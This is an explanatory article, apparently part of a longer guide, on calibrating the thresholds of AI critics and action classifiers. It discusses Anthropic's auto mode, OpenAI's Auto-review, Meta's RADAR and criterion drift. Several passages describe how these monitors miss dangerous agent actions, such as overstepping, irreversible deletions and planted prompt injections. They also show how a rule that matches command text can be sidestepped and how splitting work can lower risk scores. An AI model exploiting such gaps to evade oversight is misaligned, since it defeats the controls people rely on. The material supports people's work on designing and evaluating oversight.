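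Suppose the quick critic is the one in the running example, with d' = 2 and a lenient threshold of 0.10. It flags 97% of the flawed changes and 46% of the sound ones. The careful critic then confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. Together they catch 175 errors (87%) and raise 226 false alarms (2.3% of the sound changes). The quick critic alone would need a threshold of 2 to raise that few false alarms, and it would then catch only 100 errors. Raising the threshold removes the flag from every change with weak evidence of a flaw, whereas the careful critic re-examines those changes and keeps the flag on most of the flawed ones.

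The careful critic reviews only what the quick critic flags, so however good it is, it cannot catch errors the quick critic misses. The quick critic therefore has to flag readily.

### How the careful critic sets the quick one's threshold

The formula for a human reviewer also works here. If r is the cost of one careful check, the quick critic should flag a change when its likelihood ratio exceeds

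((1 − p) / p) × (r + F₂A) / (H₂M − r)

The table applies this to the running example, where a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms and running a careful check is as bad as a tenth of a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes half an hour of an engineer's time, a careful check is equivalent to losing three minutes.

| Arrangement | Quick critic's threshold | Careful checks | Errors caught (of 200) | False alarms | Total cost |
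|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick critic alone | 0.99 | 0 | 169 | 1,579 | 3,141 |
| Careful critic alone | – | 10,000 | 180 | 490 | 2,490 |
| Both | 0.10 | 4,723 | 175 | 226 | 1,954 |
| Both, if careful checks cost five times as much | 0.75 | 2,402 | 161 | 111 | 3,262 |
| Both, if the careful critic confirms only 70% of correct flags | 0.22 | 4,235 | 135 | 202 | 3,889 |

When the careful critic is accurate and uses few resources, the quick critic can flag almost half of all changes. It should flag fewer when careful checks use more resources or discard more correct flags. In the last two rows, the pair does worse than the quick critic alone, even at the pair's best threshold. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result in medicine, where adding a test can make a whole sequence of tests perform worse. It also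 describes methods that search for all the tests' thresholds together, since the best threshold for each test depends on the others.

Sound changes account for 4,529 of the 4,723 careful checks in the third row. The number of careful checks therefore depends mainly on the quick critic's false-alarm rate and hardly at all on how common errors are. *StepShield* (2026) found the same pattern in a monitor for AI agents, where simple pattern-matching rules passed unclear steps to a language model. When the rate of misbehaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps passed on rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

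Alternatively, the quick critic can decide the clear cases in both directions and pass on only the uncertain ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using requests that might assist a cyberattack. Their quick critic was a probe, a small classifier that reads internal state Gemini already computes, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Requests scoring below a lower threshold passed, those above an upper threshold counted as attacks, and a language model judged the rest. One combination had a lower error than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to the language model, and sending more raised it, though the margins of error were wide.

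Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. Under the expected-cost rule, if one request in 10,000 were an attack, those weights would amount to treating a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

Sending only uncertain cases to the careful critic requires a quick critic whose confidence is low when it is wrong. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested decision models as quick judges of which of two answers was better, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the careful judge. On one benchmark, a strong quick judge matched Opus's accuracy while sending it 17% of the cases, at about a fifth of the cost. A weak quick judge had to send 80% to come within a point of Opus's accuracy. The confidence cutoffs did not always work on new data. On another benchmark, the quick judge Jev sent Opus no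 cases, and Subramanian concludes that setting the cutoff takes a few hundred labelled items from the work in question.

### When both critics make the same mistakes

A team that measures the careful critic on all changes, instead of only on those the quick critic flags, has to assume that the two critics make mistakes independently. Suppose, in the running example, the careful critic automatically confirmed half of the quick critic's false alarms and judged the rest as before. It would confirm 52.5% of the quick critic's false alarms instead of 5%, and the pair would raise about 2,380 false alarms instead of 226. Even after the team reset the quick critic's threshold, the total cost would be 3,351, more than with the quick critic alone.

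*Agentic Security* (2026) models this kind of copying and shows that the careful critic's likelihood ratio falls to 1 when the copying is complete, so its agreement adds no information. Shared misses do less harm. If both critics overlook the same subtle errors, the careful one misses fewer of the errors the quick one caught, and the pair's hit rate is higher than it would be if their misses were independent.

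Asking the same critic again is a poor second check. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following a positive medical test with a different test, because whatever caused the first wrong result may cause the next. Mahmud's hardware reviewers had the same weakness, since they nearly always repeated their first verdict. *Agentic Security* recommends a careful critic from another company, one that uses another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule that checks something the quick critic cannot fake.

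Giving a critic new evidence seems to help more than making it stricter. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, gave AI reviewers pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where the command did harm in only one. Reviewers that saw only text tended to block both commands or neither. When one reviewer was shown more of the conversation, it stopped more of the harm, but the share of harmless commands it blocked also rose, to well over half. When it instead received a record of what the command had done in a reversible trial run, it stopped most of the harm and blocked about one harmless command in a hundred. The trial run added about half a second to each approved command.

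### Anthropic's auto mode

Auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented two-stage critic in wide use. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Fixed rules first let through routine actions such as reading files, and the classifier reviews the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and found that the classifier did better without this material.

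Stage one answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. Stage two reads the same material about each flagged action but reasons before it decides. The system can reuse most of stage one's computation, so stage two adds fairly little. The table shows each stage's results on the 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases of overstepping described earlier. The last two columns show what these rates would mean for 100,000 actions if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

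| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a block | Dangerous actions blocked (of 100) | Sound actions blocked (of 99,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 11 | 93 | 8,490 |
| Both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 208 | 83 | 400 |

Dividing the second row by the first shows that stage two keeps about 5% of stage one's false flags (0.4 / 8.5) and 89% of its correct ones (83 / 93.4). These rates come from the working pipeline, so they already include any mistakes that the two stages share.

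Stage two prevents about 8,090 false blocks but loses about 10 correct ones, or about 780 false blocks prevented for each correct block lost. Ignoring the cost of running it, stage two is therefore worth using unless missing a dangerous action is worse than about 780 false blocks. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, that threshold would be about 7,800. The flags that stage two overturns are very weak evidence of danger, since a dangerous action is only about 1.3 times as likely as a sound one to be flagged by stage one and then cleared by stage two.

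Both stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt, yet stage two overturns 95% of stage one's false flags. Those flags probably occur because stage one decides quickly and is instructed to err towards blocking, and careful reasoning can correct such errors. But reasoning cannot supply missing evidence, and it sometimes leads to the wrong answer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Changes to the prompt did not fix this without doing more harm than good.

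These estimates are rough because they rest on only 52 dangerous actions. The full pipeline missed 9 of them, and the Wilson interval for that miss rate runs from 9% to 30%. Stage two missed about 5 of the roughly 49 dangerous actions that reached it. The interval for that rate runs from 4% to 22%, so the limit of 780 false blocks could be anywhere from about 400 to nearly 2,000. Anthropic also tuned stage one on the same 52 actions, so its 6.6% miss rate may be lower than it would be on new ones.

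Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls it a large improvement over running the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Few people seem to review that carefully, judging by the paid testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands.

### Refusing with a reason

Even at an action-level false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 reviewed actions would have a one-in-three chance of at least one false block. If each block ended the session or called the user, people would soon switch the classifier off. Auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task, not to work around the block, so a false block usually requires only one retry. The agent can also ask the user for permission, except for a few categories of action that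 auto mode always refuses.

This changes how much a false alarm matters, and so the best operating point. If a false block interrupts a person for 15 minutes, 780 of them take up 195 hours, and stage two is worth using unless a miss is worse than that. If a false block causes only a minute's delay, the total is 13 hours, and many teams would consider an unwanted deletion of live data worse than that. Quick retries are therefore a reason to block more readily, but not to use stage one alone. Stage one alone would block eight or nine sound actions in every hundred, the agent would run out of acceptable alternatives, and false blocks would no longer cause only short delays.

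Each retry also gives the classifier another chance to miss something dangerous, so the limit of three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, matters. At that limit the user takes over, or auto mode ends the run if no user is present. If verdicts were independent, three sound actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times, while three dangerous ones would all be blocked 57% of the time. Real false blocks are likely to cluster, because an agent may keep retrying variants of the same sound step. Even so, several refusals in a row are much stronger evidence of trouble than one, so that is a sensible point to involve a person.

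### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, uses a sandbox in place of a quick critic. The coding agent can act inside the sandbox without review, and a separate agent judges its requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's agents stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. When the reviewing agent refuses a request, it gives a reason, as in auto mode, and repeated refusals stop the run.

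Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%. The true rate may be lower, because users sometimes approve requests they should not. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, for example by weakening security settings or deleting data irreversibly.

OpenAI's hit rate of 90.3% isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83% because the two were measured on different cases. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions, and these may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The 90.3% also covers only requests that reach the reviewer, not harm done inside the sandbox.

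A third party, Trajectory Labs, tested both systems for Anthropic with 72 attacks that planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and ran each attack ten times. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running Auto-review. This comparison shows little about the reviewers, because the agents differed so much. With no reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

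### A test built from borderline cases

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found far more misses. They wrote 128 routine maintenance requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", for simulated systems that contained both jobs the user was entitled to cancel and similar ones that had to stay. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could affect and how much was at stake. A fixed rule determined which items each request covered, and a language model used it to label the 253 agent actions that changed something. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

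Auto mode let through 81% of the 142 dangerous actions (interval 74% to 87%), partly because its fixed rules allow 51 of the 142 without review. The table compares the results for reviewed actions with the two companies' own figures.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Share blocked | Sound actions | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auto mode | 52 real cases | 83% | 10,000 ordinary actions | 0.4% |
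| Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review | Synthetic cases | 90.3% | Requests that users had approved | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, auto mode | 91 borderline cases | 29.7% | 69 borderline cases | 31.9% |

Anthropic's figures give a d' of about 3.6, but d' is about zero on the borderline cases. The classifier blocked sound actions there as often as dangerous ones, so no other threshold would have helped.

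The two results do not contradict each other, because a critic's d' depends on the items it judges. Most ordinary actions look nothing like dangerous ones, so it is easy to keep false blocks at 0.4%. Ji and colleagues deliberately removed that difference. In their test, a dangerous command and a safe one could differ only in whose job they cancelled, and the classifier does not see the command output that might have shown whose job it was. They say their miss rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which was measured on cases of overstepping in ordinary work.

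Their false-alarm rate is also somewhat inflated, because when the classifier blocked a group of acceptable commands, the agent often retried them one at a time, and each new refusal counted as another false alarm. The test used one agent model and the April 2026 version of the classifier. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the systems it protects.

Teams whose users give precise instructions can use Anthropic's figures as a rough guide. If a team's users often give vague instructions on shared systems, more of the dangerous actions will be borderline, and the miss rate will probably be well above 17%. That team would gain more from giving the classifier information about who owns each job than from making it stricter.

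## Setting different thresholds for different stakes

Knowing who owns a job also helps a team judge how much harm a wrong cancellation would do. The harm from a mistake varies widely even within one company. A bug in an internal chart may waste an hour, while a bug in the payment code may charge thousands of customers twice. The expected-cost rule therefore gives each kind of work its own threshold. In the running example, every tenfold rise in M / A lowers the best threshold by about 1.15:

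| Stakes | M / A | Break-even probability | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 17% | 2.14 | 44% | 1.6% |
| Medium | 50 | 2.0% | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |
| High | 500 | 0.2% | −0.16 | 98% | 56% |

The login change that scored 1.4 has a 4.3% chance of being flawed. The critic should flag it if the stakes are medium or high, but not if they are low.

Suppose that 7,000 of the 10,000 changes have low stakes, 2,500 medium and 500 high, and that 2% of each group are flawed. The best single threshold is 1.09, and its missed errors and false alarms are together as bad for the team as 2,839 false alarms. Using a separate threshold for each group reduces that total by 42%, to 1,638. With the single threshold, the critic flags too few high-stakes changes and misses an average of 1.8 of the 10 errors, instead of 0.15. It also flags too many low-stakes changes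 and raises 947 false alarms, instead of 111.

### Dividing a fixed review budget

The three separate thresholds produce about 900 flags. If engineers can read only 300, the team should rank the flagged changes from all three groups in a single list, by the probability of an error multiplied by the loss that catching it would avoid, and engineers should read from the top. (If some reviews take longer than others, the team should divide this product by the time each one takes.) When the 300 reviews run out, the last review in each group avoids about the same expected loss. If it did not, the team could avoid more loss by moving a review from one group to another.

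The table shows the result if engineers confirm every correct flag they read. It measures losses in false alarms.

| Stakes | Reviews | Threshold | Chance of error at the threshold | Value of the last review | Errors found | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 3.61 | 79% | 3.9 | 8 | 38 |
| Medium | 136 | 1.72 | 7.9% | 3.9 | 31 | 1,528 |
| High | 155 | 0.53 | 0.79% | 3.9 | 9 | 4,647 |

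Ranking by probability alone would assign 210 of the 300 reviews to low-stakes changes and only 15 to high-stakes ones. Engineers would find 97 errors, about twice as many as in the table, but would avoid a loss of only about 3,970 instead of 6,210. Using all 300 reviews on high-stakes changes would also avoid less, about 4,940. The last of those reviews would avoid an expected loss of 0.9, while reviewing a medium-stakes change that scored 3 would avoid about 26.

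A shortage of reviewers thus raises the threshold for every group, because each review displaces another worth 3.9. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives a similar rule for an agent that can keep searching for information or ask a person. In its worked example, the agent asks at once if asking costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When work exceeds that maximum, the operator should slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

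### Meta's risk score

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely a code change is to cause a severe fault for users. Meta held back a larger share of changes when the stakes were higher. It held back the riskiest 5% at weekends, when few engineers are available to repair faults, 10% when a fault would have a medium impact on users, and 50% at times of heavy use such as Black Friday. Engineers whose changes were held could wait until the restriction ended or ask a manager for an exception.

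On past data, holding back the riskiest 5%, 10% and 50% of changes would have caught 18.7%, 27.9% and 84.6% of severe faults. Each 1% of changes held back caught an average of 3.7% of the faults within the first 5%, but only 1.4% between 10% and 50%. Random selection would have caught 1%. A language model trained on Meta's past changes caught 1.4 times as many faults as the older score at the 5% limit, but only 1.05 times as many at the 50% limit. A better score therefore helped most when Meta held back few changes. *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source tool of the same kind, found 86.4% of the risky changes in a public test set within the 30% it ranked riskiest.

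### RADAR

Meta now also uses the score to choose which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. Over one year, changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the share of changes that people reviewed within a day fell.

RADAR expresses the risk score as a percentile. A limit of P5 admits only the safest 5% of changes, and P50 admits the safest half. The default limits depend on who or what wrote the change:

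| Source of the change | Limit |
|---|---|
| People | P5 |
| AI tools | P20 |
| AI tools with an approved clean record | P50 |

The last row applies to what Meta calls runbooks, prepared prompts for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. To qualify for automatic approval, a runbook must have completed a minimum number of changes and gone 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. A clean record suggests a low base rate of bad changes, which justifies less suspicion, as low stakes do. The limit for people may be stricter because their changes are more varied.

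An AI reviewer then reads the change. Its confidence must be at least 8 out of 10, and it must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting, added tests or the removal of unused code. Any sign of a bug, a security flaw or another listed risk sends the change to a person. Some code goes to people whatever its score, including open-source code and code covered by US financial-reporting law. Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits, much as OpenAI lets each project instruct its code reviewer. One organisation has in effect turned off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

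By the time Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. During the rollout, Meta relaxed a limit from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Across all the changes RADAR reviewed, the revert rate was one third of that for other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth of that for other changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that Meta relaxed the limit without making its code less safe.

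The comparison cannot establish this, because Meta chose these changes for their low risk, not at random. Selection alone can produce a large gap. In the 2024 figures, the safest half of changes contained only 15.4% of severe faults, so its fault rate was less than a fifth of the riskier half's. RADAR's other checks then remove all but the simplest changes. Much of the gap might therefore exist even if nobody reviewed either group.

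Relaxing the limit affected only changes between P25 and P50. Adams and colleagues give no separate incident rate for those changes, and no approval or incident rates from before the limit was relaxed. They acknowledge that other rules and models may have changed at the same time. Their rates cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including those it passed to people. If every incident came from the changes RADAR merged, the incident rate for those would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes. More direct evidence comes from experts who examined every incident. They apparently thought that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote reporting this is brief and not entirely clear.

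Meta could settle the question better with a randomised trial that sends a random half of the changes between P25 and P50 to human reviewers and compares incidents between the halves. If one human-reviewed change in 10,000 caused an incident, Meta would need about 235,000 changes in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate in the other half. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could run such a trial, but few other companies could.

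A percentile limit also has the same weakness as flagging a fixed number of changes. If a new coding model made every change riskier and Meta recalculated the percentiles, half of the changes would still fall below P50.

### Keeping the stakes out of the critic's prompt

A team with several thresholds has an extra reason to apply them in ordinary code instead of describing the harm from each error in the critic's prompt. The critic's probabilities have to mean the same thing at every level of stakes, but mentioning the stakes can change them. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) gave four AI reviewers pairs of patches for the same software problem, where one patch passed its tests and the other failed. In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch was as harmful as rejecting a good one. In the other, it was ten times as harmful, and the prompt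 also included the matching threshold of about 9%.

With the 10-to-1 prompt, the reviewers' decisions produced a loss of between 1.4 and 3.7 units per pair, while rejecting every patch would have produced a loss of 1. When ordinary code applied the same 10-to-1 threshold to the probabilities that the reviewers had given under equal penalties, the loss fell to between 1.00 and 1.13. Three of the reviewers had mostly followed the threshold, so much of the extra loss came from the probabilities they gave under the 10-to-1 prompt. One of them, Mistral, gave exactly the threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases where other evidence suggested that the patch was sound.

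The reported probabilities moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average between the two prompts, but most of this movement also occurred when Kudum and colleagues repeated an identical prompt. Changing the stakes added 2 to 7 points, and for one reviewer that addition could have been due to chance. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* also found that small models changed their stated probabilities when only the payoffs changed.

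Leaving the threshold to the model's own judgement is no better. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act on it or ask a person. GPT-5-mini asked half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano asked half the time when it was 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake was four times as bad as asking raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%, or to 79% when the model could also reason at length.

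### Extreme and irreversible losses

As the stakes rise, the best threshold eventually flags almost everything. In the running example, the false-alarm rate is 91% when M / A is 5,000 and 99% when it is 50,000. With a weaker critic, this happens at lower stakes. Kudum and colleagues' best system, which combined each reviewer with a second model, accepted 58–68% of patches at equal costs and none at a cost ratio of 10. Half the patches in their test were bad, so a ratio of 10 required about as much evidence of soundness as a ratio of 500 does at a base rate of 2%. With that requirement, the running example's critic would still pass 44% of sound changes.

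*Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) argues that a system is badly built if its escalation threshold cannot be adjusted when the potential loss changes. The average loss from catastrophes is their frequency times the miss rate times the harm each missed one does. A fixed threshold leaves the miss rate unchanged, so if each catastrophe becomes ten times as harmful, the average loss also rises tenfold. To prevent this, the operator can cut the miss rate to a tenth or cap the harm, for instance with a spending limit. Qian prefers both to relying on an estimate of how often catastrophes happen, because past records are a poor guide to very rare events. Capping the harm also reduces false alarms. If good backups cut M / A from 500 to 50 in the running example, the false-alarm rate at the best threshold falls from 56% to 16%.

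Anthropic and OpenAI also use flat prohibitions. Anthropic's auto mode settings include "soft" blocks, which a clear request from the user can override, and "hard" blocks, which remain even if the user clearly asks. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite a shared project's history with a forced push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Sending code or secrets to an untrusted outside destination is hard-blocked, so users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar scale: low- and medium-risk actions can proceed, high-risk ones need the user's authorisation, and critical ones never run. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer may refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of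 refusal.

A flat prohibition stops some harmless actions because it ignores the evidence about each case. But little is lost when the calculated threshold would flag 99% of sound work anyway. With a prohibition, the team also doesn't have to estimate an extreme loss that nobody can estimate well, and an agent or attacker has no exception to argue for. Qian's objection is much weaker if the people accountable for the system can change the prohibition but the agent cannot.

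Even a hard block misses some actions, because Anthropic's classifier must first recognise that the block applies. Fixed rules that match the text of a command avoid this judgement, but a command can accidentally fail to match them. For example, a rule that asks for approval of every command beginning with "git push" does not match a command that does the same thing but names a folder between "git" and "push". For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

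Handing extreme cases to a person helps only if that person is more likely to be right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for an agent that can pass its task to a more reliable one. At the final step, the agent should do so if its own chance of success is below

q − γ / L

where q is the other's chance of success, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the loss from failure. If q is 95% and γ is 1, the threshold is 75% for a loss of 5, 93% for a loss of 50 and 94.8% for a loss of 500. It never exceeds 95%, however large the loss. The same limit applies to a tired human reviewer, whose q may be far lower.

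### Misjudged stakes and divided work

Someone has to judge the stakes of an action before a threshold can be set to match, and people often disagree about them. Reviewers who labelled the 125 agent actions in Turan's simulation agreed only moderately about which were risky, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Many misjudgements do no harm because they don't change the decision. As with uncertain costs, mistaking medium stakes for low ones matters only for changes whose chance of error lies between the two break-even probabilities, here 2% and 17%. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves a corresponding result for misjudged probabilities. In its example of a failed software test at Mozilla, the response with the lowest expected cost changes only where the chance of a real fault reaches 12.5% or 75%, so estimating 30% when the true chance is 50% leads to the same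 response.

When a misjudgement does matter, underestimating the stakes is worse than overestimating them. In the running example, using the low-stakes threshold for a high-stakes change adds an average loss equivalent to 4.9 false alarms, while the reverse mistake adds 0.5. If the stakes are uncertain, the team should choose the threshold using the average M / A. A change with a 10% chance of high stakes and a 90% chance of low stakes has an average M / A of about 55, so it needs roughly the medium-stakes threshold.

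Splitting work into smaller pieces can also get around a limit. Meta's 2024 score depended partly on how many files and lines a change touched, so splitting a risky change could lower the score of every piece. Sometimes splitting also lowers the actual risk, because small changes are easier to check and undo. But five small changes that together replace a payment system still put the whole system at risk. A team can guard against this by adding up the stakes across a task or a day. RADAR's daily caps, which range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook, also limit how much harm one source can do before someone notices.

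The highest-stakes group often has too few errors to measure the critic's hit rate precisely. The running example has only 10 high-stakes errors, so even if the critic caught them all, the 95% lower limit on its hit rate would be 74%, well below the 98% that the model predicts. RADAR's incident-free records have the same problem. A runbook capped at 10 changes a day completes at most 600 in 60 days, so even with no incidents, its true incident rate could be as high as 1 in 200. At 2,000 changes a day, the upper limit on that rate would be 1 in 40,000.

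Catastrophes are even rarer because, as Qian points out, a well-run system stops producing them. For ordinary errors, a team can measure one ROC curve for all its work and vary only the threshold. This assumes that errors in payment code are as easy to spot as errors elsewhere. The team should check that assumption against whatever payment errors it has.

Finally, people may find varying thresholds hard to predict, since the same command can run in one project and not in another. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is less predictable than traditional security systems in return for being more flexible. With Anthropic's settings, even colleagues can get different results, because a developer's personal exception can override an organisation's soft block. When the classifier refuses an action, Claude Code names the matching rule, and the user can look up its full wording. A team with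 its own critic can do the same, and can publish a short list of high-stakes projects and actions in advance.

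## What shifts a critic's criterion after it is set

Users know what to expect from a published threshold only while the critic keeps scoring work the same way. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a few earlier verdicts in the critic's context can change how readily it flags, even if the threshold stays the same. This unintended change is called criterion drift.

### Three explanations for the same flag count

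Teams usually notice drift when the number of flags rises or falls, but the count alone does not show why. Suppose the critic in the running example has been raising 1,723 flags per 10,000 changes at t = 1, and then starts raising about 2,400. The table compares three possible explanations.

| What changed | Flags | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
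| Nothing (the original results) | 1,723 | 168 | 32 | 1,555 | 10% |
| Criterion: every change scores 0.25 higher | 2,400 | 179 | 21 | 2,221 | 7% |
| Sensitivity: only sound changes score 0.25 higher | 2,389 | 168 | 32 | 2,221 | 7% |
| Base rate: 12% of changes are flawed instead of 2% | 2,406 | 1,010 | 190 | 1,396 | 42% |

If every change scores 0.25 higher, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold to 0.75. The criterion c falls from 0 to −0.25 and d' stays at 2, so the team can undo the drift by raising the threshold by 0.25.

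If scores rise only for sound code changes, perhaps because the coding model has adopted an unusual style, d' falls to 1.75 and no threshold will restore the old results. The threshold has not moved, but c is now −0.13 because the midpoint between the two curves has shifted. A team that looked only at c would think the critic had become slightly more suspicious.

If the extra flags come from a rise in the base rate, the critic hasn't changed. False alarms have fallen, and the best threshold under the expected-cost rule has dropped from 0.99 to 0.04. Raising the threshold to reduce the flags would be a serious mistake.

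The team can use precision to quickly tell a shift in base rate from a moved criterion or lost sensitivity. Telling the last two apart is harder. Both produce a false-alarm rate of 23%, and they differ by only 11 caught errors in 10,000 changes, so the team needs a test set with many known errors.

### An agent's account of its own work

AI agents often submit an account of the steps they took along with the finished work. Chen and colleagues found that a confident account made some critics too suspicious, although one might expect it to make them too trusting. They gave five AI critics 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant to a user with several requirements, such as a low price, good food and good service. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke one. The critics also saw excerpts from real customer reviews, and whenever a recommendation broke a requirement,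 one of the excerpts revealed it.

The experiment varied only two things. One was the assistant's account, which was absent, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough of each requirement, or a walkthrough that also claimed to have rechecked the requirement that the wrong recommendation broke. The other was whether each review excerpt carried a label naming the restaurant it described. The overseers judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments. These are the pooled results without labels:

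| Assistant's account | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim to have rechecked | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers caught nearly every error, and in 98% of those cases they named the requirement that was broken. But as the account grew more detailed, they rejected correct work more often, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop to a shift in the criterion, since d' did not decline.

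The evidence about d' is weaker than the table suggests, because d' is hard to measure when hit rates are so close to 100%. The published rates imply that the overseers missed 4 of 285 errors with no account and none with a detailed one. If they had still missed 4 with a detailed account, d' would have fallen to about 1.9, and the result would have looked partly like a loss of sensitivity. The rise in false alarms is much more certain.

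That rise came mostly from three open models. From no account to the most elaborate one, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 it rose by around 10 points, which could have been due to chance.

With the most elaborate account, labelling the evidence cut false alarms by 32 percentage points for Qwen3-Next, 28 for Gemma 3 and 21 for MiniMax. The overseer said it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described in about 60% of the wrong rejections without labels, and in none of those with labels. Even with labels, false alarms rose as the account became more detailed, from 5% to 30% for Gemma 3. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that it was met.

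A team cannot always use the critic's confidence to filter out these false alarms. Qwen3-Next's reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma 3's confidence distinguished the two cases better, averaging 75.6 and 91.3.

Because the evidence always revealed the error, the experiment did not test hidden errors. A persuasive account might well lead a critic to overlook a bug that only a further test would expose.

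Chen and colleagues also calculate when a detailed account is worth showing to the overseer. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, showing it prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. With the same effect at the running example's base rate of 2%, the account would prevent about 3 misses in 10,000 changes and add 2,058 false alarms, or about 735 for each miss prevented. A team that accepts at most 50 false alarms per miss prevented should leave the account out, as Anthropic's auto mode does for a different reason.

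### A new version of the model

Providers replace their models every few months, and the new version may apply a very different standard even when the prompt stays the same. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 10%. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved towards acceptance in either comparison. On a smaller set, a rule that flagged every paper rated below 3 out of 4 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers under Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 under Opus 5.5.

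Much of this looks like a moved criterion, because the two Opus versions still ranked papers in a similar order. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.9 for two runs of the same version. Even when told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 5.5 accepted 12% of the papers and Opus 4.6 accepted 92%.

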